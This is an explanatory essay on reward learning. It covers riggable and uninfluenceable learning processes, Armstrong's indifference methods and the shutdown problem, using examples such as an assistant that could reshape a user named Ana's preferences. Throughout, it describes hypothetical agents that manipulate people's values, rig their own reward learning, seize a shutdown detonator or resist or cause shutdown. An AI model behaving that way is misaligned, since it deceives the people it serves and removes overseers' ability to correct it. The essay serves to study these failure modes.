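Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what different kinds of data reveal about rewards that an agent collects over time. Suppose people compare whole histories, all beginning at the start, with Bradley-Terry noise. Even unlimited data can't distinguish a reward function R from

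R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state, γ the discount rate, and Φ any function of the state that has the same value k in every initial state. When we add up the discounted rewards, each Φ term cancels with one from the next step, leaving only −k from the start. The total for every history therefore shifts by the same constant. Preferences between gambles on histories leave the unit open as well.

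If people can also compare fragments of any length, including an empty fragment, the scores have a natural zero, because an empty fragment always scores 0. Ana might be able to say whether she would rather spend a month on the farm or skip the month altogether. But using such comparisons to put both versions of her on one scale assumes that skipping a month is equally good or bad for the musician and the gardener.

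Comparisons may not fit any set of scores. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a test for this based on log odds, the logarithm of the odds that people choose one option over another. For scores to fit, the log odds of a over b, b over c and c over a must add up to zero, and likewise around every other cycle. People who notice different things in different pairs will usually fail this test. But people with a steady preference for familiar formats can pass it, even if they wouldn't endorse that preference on reflection.

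The missing constant is harmless if an agent has only one reward function, because adding a constant changes the value of every policy by the same amount. It can matter when the agent can influence which of several reward functions it ends up with.

### When the constants cancel

Suppose the agent follows policy π, which leads to the complete history h with probability P(h | π). A learning process then looks at the history and gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h). The value of the policy is

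V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R(h)

Now add a constant c(R) to each reward function. Each function can have a different constant. The new value is

V(π) + Σ_R c(R) P(R | π)

where P(R | π) = Σ_h P(h | π) P(R | h) is the overall probability of ending up with R under policy π.

If that probability is the same under every policy, so is the extra term, and the agent's choice can't change. If it differs between policies for some R, we can always change the choice by adding a constant to R alone. If the constant is large enough, the best policies will be those that make R as likely as possible, and if it is negative enough, they will be those that make R as unlikely as possible. The choice is therefore unaffected by all such constants exactly when the agent's policy can't change the probability of ending up with any of the reward functions.

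For example, suppose that giving Ana gardening magazines raises the chance that she becomes a gardener from 10% to 30%. Adding 10 to the gardener's function adds 3 to the value of giving her the magazines and only 1 to the value of not giving them. That difference of 2 could easily determine which option has the higher value, even though adding the constant changes nothing about what either version of Ana wants.

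Initial reward and natural-shifts reward pass this test. Scoring an outcome by the resulting person's preferences fails it, as does Pettigrew's weighted average when a choice determines which selves exist. Zero-one scaling hides the failure without fixing it, because it sets a zero for each function and the assistant can still gain by producing whichever version of the person scores higher as a result. Passing the test doesn't fix the unit for each function, so a fixed-weight sum still needs an exchange rate between them.

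### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. The paper's main property, unriggability, is close to the condition above.

They describe a history as a sequence of n actions and observations. An environment μ gives the probability of each observation, given what has happened so far. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior ξ, a probability for each possible environment. A learning process ρ gives probabilities P(R | hₙ, ρ) to reward functions after a complete history hₙ. The expected reward function after that history is

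e(hₙ) = Σ_R P(R | hₙ, ρ) R

This is itself a reward function. For example, if R₁ and R₂ are equally likely, it is ½R₁ + ½R₂.

A learning process is unriggable if, after every partial history hₘ, the sum

Σ P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) e(hₙ), taken over all complete histories hₙ,

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is riggable. In other words, the agent can't push the expected reward function in any direction. Bayesian updating has a similar property, since someone who expects tomorrow's evidence to change her mind in a particular direction should change it now.

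A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine which reward function is right. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that

P(R | hₙ, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | hₙ, ξ)

The agent's actions can then reveal which environment it is in, but they can't alter the answer. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

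Unriggability fixes the expected reward function, while translation invariance fixes the probability of each reward function. If all the probabilities are fixed, so is the expectation. The converse holds if the reward functions are affinely independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted combination of the others with weights that sum to 1 (negative weights are allowed). If two policies gave the same expected function but different probabilities, we could subtract one expectation from the other and write one of the functions as such a combination. Any two different functions are affinely independent, so the two conditions are equivalent when the musician and the gardener are the only possibilities.

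With a third version of Ana, adding a constant can make an unriggable process riggable. Suppose the value she gives each outcome is exactly halfway between the values the musician and the gardener give it. One policy certainly produces this third Ana, and another has an equal chance of producing the musician or the gardener. The expected reward function is the same under both policies, so a choice between them doesn't make the process riggable. Adding a constant to the third Ana's function does make it riggable, because the constant benefits only the first policy, and a large enough one will make that policy win.

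*Probabilities, weights, sums* (Armstrong, 2020) explains why the definition ignores such differences. If an agent won't learn anything more about its reward function, probabilities behave exactly like weights. An agent with a 50% chance each of R₁ and R₂ should therefore act the same as one with a 50% chance each of 1.5R₁ − 0.5R₂ and 1.5R₂ − 0.5R₁, because both pairs average to the same function. This is true once all the functions are on one scale. If each function could still have its own constant, we need the stricter condition on probabilities.

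### Asking a parent

In the paper's main example, a child must choose between becoming a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as settling the matter. The banker's reward function gives 10 whatever happens, and the doctor's gives 1, because banking is supposed to provide rewards more easily. The same learning process can have any of the three properties, depending on what the child expects the parents to say.

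| What the child expects | Type of learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, on banker or doctor with equal probability | uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | riggable |

If the parents agree, either one can reveal the answer. If all four combinations of their answers are equally likely, each parent has a 50% chance of saying banker, so the child can't raise the chance of either career by choosing whom to ask. But the process is still influenceable. In the environment where the mother would say banker and the father doctor, banker must be right for the mother's answer to be decisive, and doctor must be right for the father's to be. No fact about the environment can make both true. In this case, the child already knows what each parent will say, so choosing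 whom to ask is effectively picking a career.

Now suppose that asking the mother costs 1 point according to both reward functions. The child still asks her, since she says banker and the result is 10 − 1 = 9. Asking the father gives only 1. Yet the banker's function and the doctor's function both rate asking the father higher:

| | Asking the mother | Asking the father |
|---|---|---|
| Banker's function | 9 | 10 |
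| Doctor's function | 0 | 1 |
| Function the child ends up with | banker's | doctor's |
| Score the child receives | 9 | 1 |

The two functions differ only by a constant of 9, so they express the same preferences. If we add more than 8 to the doctor's function, the child asks the father instead. The child accepts a sure loss to gain an added constant, just as an agent maximising real-time reward gained 20 points by influencing a person when every version of her would rather be left alone.

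Giving up 1 point to become a banker would be reasonable if bankers really were happier than doctors and the 9 points measured how much happier. But then how happy each career would make the child should be part of a single reward function that covers both careers. The child in the example is supposed to be finding out what to value, and a process that selects the most easily satisfied answer doesn't find that out.

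### Giving up reward with certainty

Armstrong and colleagues say that one policy sacrifices reward with certainty to another if every possible outcome of the first is worse than every possible outcome of the second, according to every reward function the agent could learn. They prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never does this. They also prove (Theorem 7) that a process is riggable if and only if some affine relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. An affine relabelling replaces each reward function with another so that a mixture of two functions becomes the same mixture of their replacements.

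To see why this works, take a riggable process. At some point, the agent can choose between two actions, a and a′, that lead to different expected reward functions, R₁ and R₂. We can relabel the functions so that they have these values:

| | After a | After a′ |
|---|---|---|
| R₁, expected if the agent takes a | 1 | 2 |
| R₂, expected if the agent takes a′ | −1 | 0 |

Taking a gives 1, since the agent then expects R₁, and taking a′ gives 0, since it then expects R₂. The agent therefore takes a, although both functions score a′ one point higher. The proof sets the value of every other action to 0, so no other action is better. Here too, the two functions differ by a constant of 2 over the two actions.

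The theorem shows that we can't rely on the structure of a riggable process for protection, because whether the agent accepts a sure loss depends on the numbers somebody puts into the process. It doesn't show that every riggable agent will behave this badly. A relabelling can replace people's preferences with quite different ones, and the preferences that lead to the bad behaviour may be ones nobody has.

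Riggable processes can also lead agents to waste effort justifying what they have already done. In *Reward function learning* (2018), Armstrong describes a household robot that can cook two pizzas or wash up a mud splatter, and can also push levers that set its task to cooking or washing. Its best policy is to cook the pizzas and then walk over and push the cooking lever, which earns 0.8 after a small penalty for each turn. If the robot stopped after cooking, it would get 0.95 under the cooking reward function, but its official reward function would still be an even mixture of cooking and washing, which gives only 0.45.

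### Winning by losing at chess

Unriggable processes can still reward manipulation. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black in a game of chess. Its reward function gives 1 when white wins if it plays white, and 1 when black wins if it plays black. Before the flip, the agent can choose to swap the two reward functions without changing which side it will play.

Each reward function has a 50% chance whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent gets its reward when the opponent wins, and losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the functions and loses. Adding any constant c to one of the reward functions would raise the value of both policies by c/2, so this manipulation is translation invariant.

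A comment on a post by Armstrong relates riggability to the average treatment effect, which measures how much an intervention changes an outcome on average. In the chess example, the swap has no average effect on the reward function, but it reverses the reward function in every game.

Ana's assistant could do something similar. Suppose the city orchestra has a vacancy with probability one half, and that without interference Ana would take up gardening exactly when there was a vacancy. The assistant could arrange for her to take it up exactly when there was no vacancy. She would become a gardener half the time either way. If we score by the resulting person, her average score rises from 9.5 to 10, because whenever she is still a musician, the orchestra now has a place for her.

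The arrangement also satisfies constrained real-time reward, which only requires that each possible history of Ana's preferences remain as likely as under inaction. The assistant keeps those probabilities the same but changes which preferences she has in which circumstances, so in every case she wants something different from what she would have wanted otherwise. Whether this is objectionable may depend on how the assistant does it. Telling her about the vacancy before she commits to a gardening course seems fine, while talking her out of music because the orchestra is full seems less so.

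An uninfluenceable process rules out the chess trick, because the coin then determines the right reward function whatever the agent does. But Armstrong and colleagues prove in Theorem 4 that being unriggable and being uninfluenceable are nearly equivalent. If we can add enough possible environments, then for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, so the agent behaves the same way under both.

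The added environments can be strange. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (Armstrong, 2021) illustrates the theorem with the parents who answer independently. In the added environment, a ghost has already decided on the child's career and will possess whichever parent the child asks. The child sees the same answers with the same probabilities as before, but is now learning a fact about the ghost.

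The ghost version is also more stable. With ordinary parents, the process is unriggable only if "mother says banker, father says doctor" is exactly as likely as the reverse. Suppose the child learns from the father's diary that he has only a 20% chance of saying banker, while the mother still has a 50% chance. The child then has a reason to ask her. If the diary had belonged to the ghost, the news would have affected both parents' answers equally. An agent that keeps learning about the people around it is therefore unlikely to stay unriggable unless its learning process is uninfluenceable.

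### Learning the wrong thing reliably

An uninfluenceable process may still lead the agent to learn something useless. Armstrong gives the example of a robot that can ask either an adult or an infant whether to cook or wash. "Find out what the adult wants and do it" is uninfluenceable, but so are "find out what the adult wants and do the opposite" and "ask the infant". A process in which the agent never learns anything is also uninfluenceable.

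*Learning and manipulating learning* (2020) gives an example where the more sensible procedure is the riggable one. An agent wants to know whether people prefer cake or death, and can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. If it asks one at random and accepts the answer, it learns a real fact about what that guard says, although the answer may be wrong. If it first works out which guard is honest and accepts that guard's answer only once it is certain, it may learn the truth. But if death is easier to provide and the honest guard is likely to say "cake", the agent has a reason to stop investigating just before it becomes certain. It could also force that guard to say "death".

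A reader's comment on the same post raises a more basic objection. Suppose the agent is certain from the start that its reward function counts how often its human teacher smiles. Nothing it does can affect which reward function it has, so the process is unriggable, yet the agent has a strong incentive to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling. Adding a constant to the smile count wouldn't change this. The objection is correct, and the example resembles the case of the man whose assistant made him anxious about dehydration to satisfy his original wish to drink more. Translation invariance removes the incentive to gain a higher score by switching to another reward function, but the agent may still have an incentive to change people when a fixed reward function favours the results.

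### The gridworld runs

Armstrong and colleagues tested the parent example in a simulated grid four squares wide and three high. A robot starts one square from the father and two squares from the mother. A pile of money lies just north of its starting square and a stethoscope just south. The banker's function assigns 10 to the money, the doctor's assigns 1 to the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for every turn. If the robot hasn't asked either parent, it treats the two functions as equally likely.

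The researchers trained two kinds of agents with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error, and repeated the training 1,000 times for each set-up. The standard agent adopted the answer of whichever parent it asked first. The counterfactual agent used the answer it would have heard if it had gone straight to the mother. The researchers scored both agents by treating the mother's answer as correct.

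| What the agents expect the parents to say | What the standard agent learns to do | Its own estimate of its reward | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
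| They agree, but on either career | asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent knows what the mother will say but still has to visit her, because its reward function changes only when it hears the answer. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money and saves four turns. In the second case, the standard agent avoids asking a question whose answer it already knows. As long as it doesn't ask, the money counts for half of 10, but judged correctly, it has earned nothing and wasted a turn.

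The process is riggable in both cases, and we can check how much adding a constant changes the results. If we add 9 to the doctor's total for every episode, the standard agent in the first case asks the father and fetches the stethoscope, which now earns 9.7. In the second case, it now asks a parent, because asking earns 9.7 and taking the money without asking earns 9.4. The counterfactual agent does the same as before.

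The third case is unriggable, so a constant wouldn't change the standard agent's choice. The agent asks the father because he is nearer. When the parents disagree, it fetches the wrong object and gets −0.3, which lowers its average to 2.45. That figure depends on the researchers' decision to treat the mother as correct. If they had chosen the father, the standard agent would have scored 5.2 and looked perfect.

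These runs illustrate the definitions and don't show how often a real system would behave this way. The world has twelve squares, and the researchers gave each agent the possible answers and their probabilities.

### Asking what would have happened

The counterfactual agent uses a method that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The developer picks a default policy π₀, and the agent's task is to maximise the reward function it would have learned by following that policy. In each environment μ, the probability of a reward function R is

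P(R | η, μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h, ρ), taken over all complete histories h.

The agent's actual policy doesn't appear in this formula, so the agent can gather evidence about what would have happened but can't change the answer.

Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an agent whose instructions are in an envelope. If the agent is told to maximise whatever somebody wrote there an hour ago, it can't influence its goal, but if it is told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own instructions. If its task is to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it can still put a message in the envelope, but it gains nothing by doing so.

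The default policy doesn't have to be one anybody would want the agent to follow. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes a robot at a concert venue that gives wristbands to adults at the door and later sells drinks to people wearing them. It learns to give everybody a wristband so it can sell more drinks. The remedy is to reward it for serving those who would have had a wristband if it had checked everyone's identity document. The robot doesn't actually check everyone, which would annoy the customers. It gives wristbands and drinks to those it believes are old enough.

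This example works because a proper check has a clear result. For Ana, the obvious default is that the assistant does nothing. As with natural-shifts reward, this assumes that the assistant can predict the preferences she would have had without it, and that those preferences are the right ones to serve. Both assumptions become harder to defend the longer the assistant has lived with her, since after ten years without one she might have had different friends and a different job.

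Doing nothing also produces little information about what Ana wants. Armstrong's preferred default is a pure learning agent, which tries to find out what people want but doesn't try to provide it. He admits that such an agent is hard to define. Its questions could affect Ana, and the developer would have to decide which questions were acceptable before knowing how she would respond.

Armstrong and colleagues show that a process can also be made unriggable by correcting the reward function after each action, so that its expectation always equals what it would have been under the default policy. Suppose that Ana stays a musician if the assistant leaves her alone, but that a free gardening course has a 50% chance of turning her into a gardener. If she takes the course and stays a musician, the corrected function is 1.5u − 0.5v. If she becomes a gardener, it is 0.5u + 0.5v. These average to u,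 the expectation under the default policy. A constant added to v lowers one and raises the other by the same amount, so it makes no difference on average.

The corrected functions remove the assistant's incentive to push Ana either way, but they no longer match what any version of her wants. If she remains a musician, the assistant gets a bonus for outcomes she would have hated as a gardener. If she becomes a gardener, it moves her to the country town, because half of its reward function still reflects the musician's preferences.

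### Correction while the agent is running

Many people would like to be able to correct an agent after switching it on. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process that allows this "will almost certainly be riggable". A correction depends on what the human has seen, what mood she is in and what the agent has told her, and the agent's actions affect all of these. For the process to be unriggable, none of the agent's actions could alter the expected reward function.

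Suppose Ana can tell her assistant at any time that she has lost interest in music. This is valuable because people change their minds and developers make mistakes. But she is more likely to say it if the assistant has spent a year praising her tomatoes. If the assistant then serves the gardener, it can choose its reward function by choosing what to praise. Under the counterfactual method, it would use her statement only as evidence of what she would have said under the default policy. If it knew that its praise was the reason for her statement, it could keep booking rehearsals. *'Indifference' methods* acknowledges that the counterfactual approach isn't useful for giving humans actual control over the agent. An alternative is to let humans change the reward function and give the agent a compensating reward, so that it has no reason to encourage or resist the change.

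Armstrong describes the underlying difficulty in a comment on his 2018 post. When an AI asks someone about her preferences, both of them learn something about those preferences, and she also forms new ones. He thinks these effects can't be cleanly separated. People need to form new preferences because their existing ones are so incomplete, and this also gives an agent room to manipulate them.

A reader of the post was more optimistic, suggesting that the developer could train a model on examples people had labelled by how much they liked them, and that the AI could ask for the most informative labels. If the AI's beliefs obeyed the rule about expected evidence, it could never expect a series of questions to move a score in a particular direction, so it would have no reason to ask leading ones. Armstrong replied that this condition is the definition of an unriggable process. It is difficult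 to get a process that satisfies it when the agent treats a human's answer as an endorsement, because an endorsement counts even if the agent knew in advance how to obtain it.

Armstrong suggests that the advantages of human feedback may justify a little rigging, and that researchers should try to measure and control it. The formula for added constants gives one way to do this. If no choice of policy can change the probability of Ana becoming a gardener by more than one percentage point, adding 10 to the gardener's function changes the comparison between any two policies by at most 0.1. That would rarely matter if the policies differed by whole points. But adding 1,000 could change the comparison by 10, so the developer would still need some reason to believe that the error in the gardener's zero was closer to 10 than to 1,000.

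## Paying the agent a constant to cancel its preference for a change

A developer who can't find the gardener's true zero could instead set it by choosing the constant that leaves the assistant with nothing to gain by either turning Ana into a gardener or preventing that change. Armstrong has worked on several versions of this idea, which he calls indifference.

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person who holds a detonator and will blow up an AI at the first hint that it is turning against people. The AI therefore has a reason to take control of the detonator before it does anything suspicious. Armstrong's remedy is to add a constant to the AI's utility in worlds where the explosives go off, so that it expects the same utility whether they do or not and gains nothing by seizing the detonator. The developer doesn't need to understand the AI's preferences, because the constant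 is the difference between the AI's own expected utilities in the two cases.

### The price of changing one's values

Armstrong's *Proper value learning through indifference* extends this to changes in an agent's values. It begins with a donor who gives £10 a day to a malaria charity and thinks a pound given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. If she sends her £10 to Oxfam instead and someone else gives £9 to the malaria charity in return, she loses nothing, because the £10 to Oxfam is worth £1 to her. The same reasoning suggests that the right compensation for changing someone's values equals the loss they expect from the change, judged by their present values.

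These values are the agent's own. To keep them apart from Ana's u and v, call the agent's present utility function F and the one it is about to adopt G. F→G means that the change goes through, and F→F means that it fails and the agent keeps pursuing F. Armstrong first considers an agent that switches from maximising F to maximising

G + E(F | F→F) − E(F | F→G)

The last two terms are the loss that F expects from the change. Compensating for that loss doesn't make the agent indifferent, because F and G can have different zero points. If G is F − 10, the agent behaves the same way before and after the change, so the two expectations cancel. It still ends up 10 points lower, so it would resist the change. If G is F + 10, it would sacrifice up to 10 points to bring the change about.

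The corrected rule subtracts what the agent expects by its new function:

G − E(G | F→G) + E(F | F→F) + K

K stands for the constants left over from earlier changes. The update works as follows:

1. Before the change, the agent maximises F + K.
2. When the signal to change arrives, it adds the score it would expect by F if it kept pursuing F.
3. It subtracts the score it expects by G if it pursues G from now on.
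4. It then maximises G. The constants no longer depend on anything it does, so they don't affect its choices.

At the moment of change, the expected value of G and the amount subtracted cancel, so the agent expects E(F | F→F) + K, the same as if nothing had changed. A G that is easy to satisfy gives the agent no advantage, because the higher expected score is subtracted. To give "if the change fails" a definite meaning, Armstrong sends the signal through a random process that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

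### Cake or death

In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) asks when an agent that is still learning its values has a reason to interfere with what it learns. In the main example, an agent thinks it equally likely that it should produce cake or death. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which is right before it acts. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it scores at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

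One kind of agent judges its future actions by its present, undecided values. If it asks, it expects to end up with either one cake or three deaths, each of which it now counts at half its full value. Asking therefore scores 1, and the agent doesn't ask. An agent that judges its future actions by its future values avoids this mistake. When both answers are equally likely, asking scores 2. But if it has worked out that the answer will be "cake", asking scores only 1, so it prefers not to ask and to cause three deaths.

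An agent that never expects the answer to favour one view may still avoid hearing it. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths will be the easy option, of which it can make three, or the hard one, of which it can make only one. If a reliable source is going to tell it that the hard option is the moral one, cake and death would still be equally likely to be right after it listened, but it will avoid listening because it would then make one of something instead of three. Armstrong therefore requires that the agent be unable to shift its expected values given any fact, such as "cake is hard". He did not know how to build such an agent, and offered the indifferent agent as a rougher alternative.

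If an indifferent agent hears "cake", it expects 1 from baking. It gives up that 1 and receives 1.5, which is what it would have expected without the answer. If it hears "death", it expects 3, gives up that 3 and again receives 1.5. Asking and not asking therefore both score 1.5, whatever the agent foresees.

A reader of the 2014 post noticed that an agent who knows it will adopt G tomorrow still acts on F today, whereas an ideal moral reasoner would already have accounted for the change. Armstrong agreed. The indifferent agent can predict changes to its values but doesn't care about them.

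### The constant for Ana

Ana's assistant scores each outcome by the preferences Ana has in that outcome, so it uses u if she is a musician and v if she has become a gardener. If the developer records v with 3 added, the farm scores 13 and the orchestra 10, so the assistant turns her into a gardener. Subtracting 3 from the score of every outcome in which the assistant has changed her brings the farm back to 10 and restores the tie.

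In general, the constant is the best score available if Ana stays unchanged minus the best score available if she changes. A reader of the 2014 post derived the same formula by putting numbers to the donor's case. *Indifference utility functions* shows that an agent can start with a single utility function that includes such a constant. Ana's would be u if she stays a musician and v plus the constant if she doesn't.

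| Numbers for the changed version | Best unchanged score | Best changed score | Constant | Country town | Farm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| v + 3 | 10 | 13 | −3 | 5 | 10 |
| v − 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 2v | 10 | 20 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| v ÷ 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |

The orchestra and the farm tie in every row. The assistant needs neither the zero nor the unit of v, because it never compares the two women. It just treats the best life it can give the gardener and the best life it can give the musician as equally good.

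The constant has to be recalculated when circumstances change. If the orchestra fills its vacancy, the musician's best score drops to 9, and the farm would be preferred if its score stayed at 10. Recalculating the constant lowers the farm's score to 9 as well.

### Small gains before the change

When two actions are tied, any small side benefit decides between them. Suppose the musician would find a seed catalogue mildly amusing, worth 0.1 by u, and that reading it would probably turn her into a gardener. The assistant scores 10.1 if she reads it and stays a musician. It also scores 10.1 if she changes, because that is the score it would have expected if she had read the catalogue and kept her old tastes. Without the catalogue it would score only 10, so it gives her the catalogue. A developer who wants the assistant to leave her alone would need a further rule, such as a veto on departures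 from inaction.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, prove a more general result about an agent with a shutdown button. The agent normally maximises one function, but if someone presses the button, it maximises another that rewards shutting down safely. A constant makes the two cases equally good. The agent will then accept any loss by the shutdown function for the slightest gain by the normal one. For example, if it writes software for heavy machinery, it won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button.

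The same would happen if Ana owned the farm and had an even chance of taking up gardening on her own. Selling the farm would buy a better cello, worth an extra 0.1 to her if she stayed a musician, but if she became a gardener, her best remaining option would be the country town, worth 5. If the assistant keeps the farm, it scores 10 whether or not she changes. If it sells, it scores 10.1 if she stays a musician and 5 − 5 + 10.1 = 10.1 if she doesn't, so it sells. Without the constant, selling would average 7.55 and the assistant would keep the farm.

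Arbital's *Utility indifference* traces the problem to the minus sign in front of the second function. If the agent lowers its expected utility under that function, its compensation rises by the same amount. The page credits the argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein. They also consider an agent that ignores future changes in the constant when it plans. Such an agent would disapprove of its later self, which will use a different constant.

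Armstrong accepts that the agent will give up anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and says that indifference requires this, though it may be undesirable. The paper has another result that is just as awkward. Suppose the assistant can arrange a modest concert for Ana today or a better one next spring, and knows that she will be a gardener by then. It waits for spring, because that would be the better plan if she stayed a musician. When spring comes, it serves Ana as a gardener, so it arranges no concert at all.

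In the comments on the 2014 post, Christiano said that this amounts to making the agent almost certain that the change won't happen, and that the usual objections to giving an agent wildly false beliefs apply. Armstrong answered that the agent's beliefs are all true and that it can't gain by using its belief about the change. This avoids deceiving the agent, but Ana still misses her concert, as she would if the agent held the false belief.

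An indifferent agent also has little reason to stay indifferent. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* notes that an agent that deleted the compensation would neither gain nor lose any expected reward. The suggested repair is to subtract slightly less than the full value expected under the new function, so that the agent would lose something by deleting the term. This is harmless if the change comes at a fixed time, but Ana's assistant can choose whether to change her. If it subtracted only 99% of the farm's 13 points, the farm would score 10.13 and the assistant would choose it.

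### Which alternative sets the payment

Soares and colleagues calculate the constant from the average score in the cases where the button isn't pressed. This gives the agent another incentive, which is to have the button pressed whenever its score would otherwise be low. In their example, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it averages 5 if it only watches the coin. It can also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the average over those cases is 10, and the agent gets 10 after tails too.

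With this constant, Ana's assistant would also gain by making her a gardener exactly when the orchestra has no vacancy. Basing the constant on what would have happened in the same case without the change fixes this. When there is no vacancy, that value is 9, and the advantage disappears.

Armstrong's random blocking event is one way to ask that question, but *All the indifference designs* points out that a person who presses a button and sees nothing happen will behave differently from someone who decided not to press it. Similarly, a musician who has sat through a year of gardening talk without changing may be sick of her assistant. Her score doesn't measure how well she would have done if the assistant had left her alone.

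The timing of the calculation also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a payment equal to the value an agent would expect once it has reached a shutdown button. The agent may still gain by avoiding the button. If merely discussing gardening with Ana lowered the assistant's prospects, a payment calculated after the discussion would also give it a reason to change the subject.

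### Changes that other people cause

An indifferent assistant has no reason to protect Ana from a betting company that would turn her into a gambler, because it loses nothing if it receives the usual compensation. Armstrong similarly admits that an indifferent AI might dismantle the shutdown button if it needed the parts.

One reader of the 2014 post objected that the agent wouldn't resist a saboteur, or might overwrite its utility function with a shorter one to free up memory. Armstrong replied that the compensation applies only to changes the developer has specified, such as those that follow certain conversations with certain people, and that the agent will resist all others. Another reader worried about corrupt or mistaken programmers, and thought the donor's kind of compensation, measured by the agent's present values, would be safer against rogue updates. The post acknowledges that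 an agent with stupid criteria for changing its values will change them stupidly, and the formula offers no protection against bad instructions from authorised people.

The developer would have to specify which changes in Ana trigger the payment. Suppose only changes that she chooses after careful thought count. After any other change, the assistant could keep using u, but then it would have a reason to keep her away from a friend with an allotment. If it used v with the extra 3 points instead, it would have a reason to change her in a way that doesn't count. Paying for every change avoids both problems but leaves her unprotected from the betting company.

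Compensating one agent also does nothing about other agents' incentives. *Indifference* (Armstrong, 2019) describes two self-driving cars training on an icy track for a race in the tropics. If a car skids, its controllers brake it remotely and compensate it, so that it won't learn to avoid ice. Each car then learns to push its rival onto the ice. A car with a 40% chance of winning can guarantee a win this way, which raises its expected reward from 0.4 to 1.

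The solution compensates both cars whenever the controllers intervene with either. The braked car receives 0.6 and its rival loses 0.6, so neither gains from the ice. David Manheim objected in the comments that this requires detailed knowledge of every agent involved, and that a newcomer could upset the balance. An assistant working for a seed company would be such a newcomer in Ana's life, and its developer would have little reason to make it give up what it gained by converting her.

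### When the change would do her good

The constant removes the extra 3 points whether they come from a bookkeeping choice or from good evidence that Ana would be better off as a gardener, and it would also remove 300. An indifferent assistant therefore has no reason to offer her therapy that would change what she wants, however much the therapy would help.

This indifference is intentional. In the 2014 post, Armstrong argues that an AI with a strong desire for better values would be dangerous because nobody knows how it would pursue them. He considers it safer to make the AI indifferent and control any wish for improvement through a separate, adjustable component. He says this component would upset the balance, but by an amount that developers could estimate precisely. In Ana's case, a bonus of 1 for becoming a gardener would put the farm ahead by 11 to 10. The developer can predict that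 effect exactly, but deciding whether she should get the bonus requires the comparison that the constant was meant to avoid.

Indifference can also stop an agent from finding out what someone already wants. Suppose Ana's preferences are settled, but the assistant thinks u and v are equally likely. If it acts without asking, its best choice is the country town, with an expected score of 5.5. If it asks first, it can choose her favourite, which scores 10, so an ordinary agent would give up as much as 4.5 points for the answer. An indifferent agent scores 5.5 either way and wouldn't spend a minute asking. Armstrong's *Learning values versus indifference* describes this trade-off. An ordinary learner wants to protect the learning process but may also want to bias it, while an indifferent agent wants to do neither. Armstrong tried to use constants to remove only the wish to bias learning, but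 couldn't get this to work.

*The best value indifference method (so far)* returns to correcting the reward function after each action. The correction cancels only the shift that the agent causes, and lets the agent learn freely from what it observes. One version keeps all weights between 0 and 1, which rules out mixtures such as 1.5u − 0.5v. If gardening magazines raise Ana's chance of becoming a gardener from 10% to 30%, the weight on v must still average 10%. The assistant therefore gives v no weight if she stays a musician and one third if she becomes a gardener, since 30% of one third is 10%.

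The assistant no longer gains by biasing what it learns, and unlike the agent with the coin, it doesn't act as though unlikely events were likely. But it now serves the gardener mostly as if she were a musician. With the table's original numbers, its mixture of two thirds u and one third v ranks the orchestra first. The method again needs an exchange rate, because it adds the two functions together. Armstrong acknowledges that the agent's reward function can drift away from the one people want it to follow. He expects this drift to discourage bias, since the agent tends to do better when people share its aims.

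Christiano thought the approach unnecessary, since an agent could hold beliefs about what is really valuable and revise them as evidence comes in. Armstrong objected that somebody would then have to define what people would say "freely, unpressured and unmanipulated". Christiano answered that an agent with a sensible model of people would treat their statements as effects of what they want, so it would learn nothing by pressuring them into saying something else. He added that developers wouldn't have to define pressure, only describe some environment free of it. Christiano's approach suits an assistant trying to discover Ana's existing wishes. It is less helpful when the assistant can change those wishes, because the converted gardener sincerely reports what she now wants.

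### Having no preference at all

Later work suggests that the difficulty lies in combining indifference with ordinary utility maximisation. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button, even when doing so leaves them worse off in other ways. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that no agent can coherently and robustly satisfy both a weak form of indifference to an event and a condition requiring it to bet sensibly when its options make the event equally likely.

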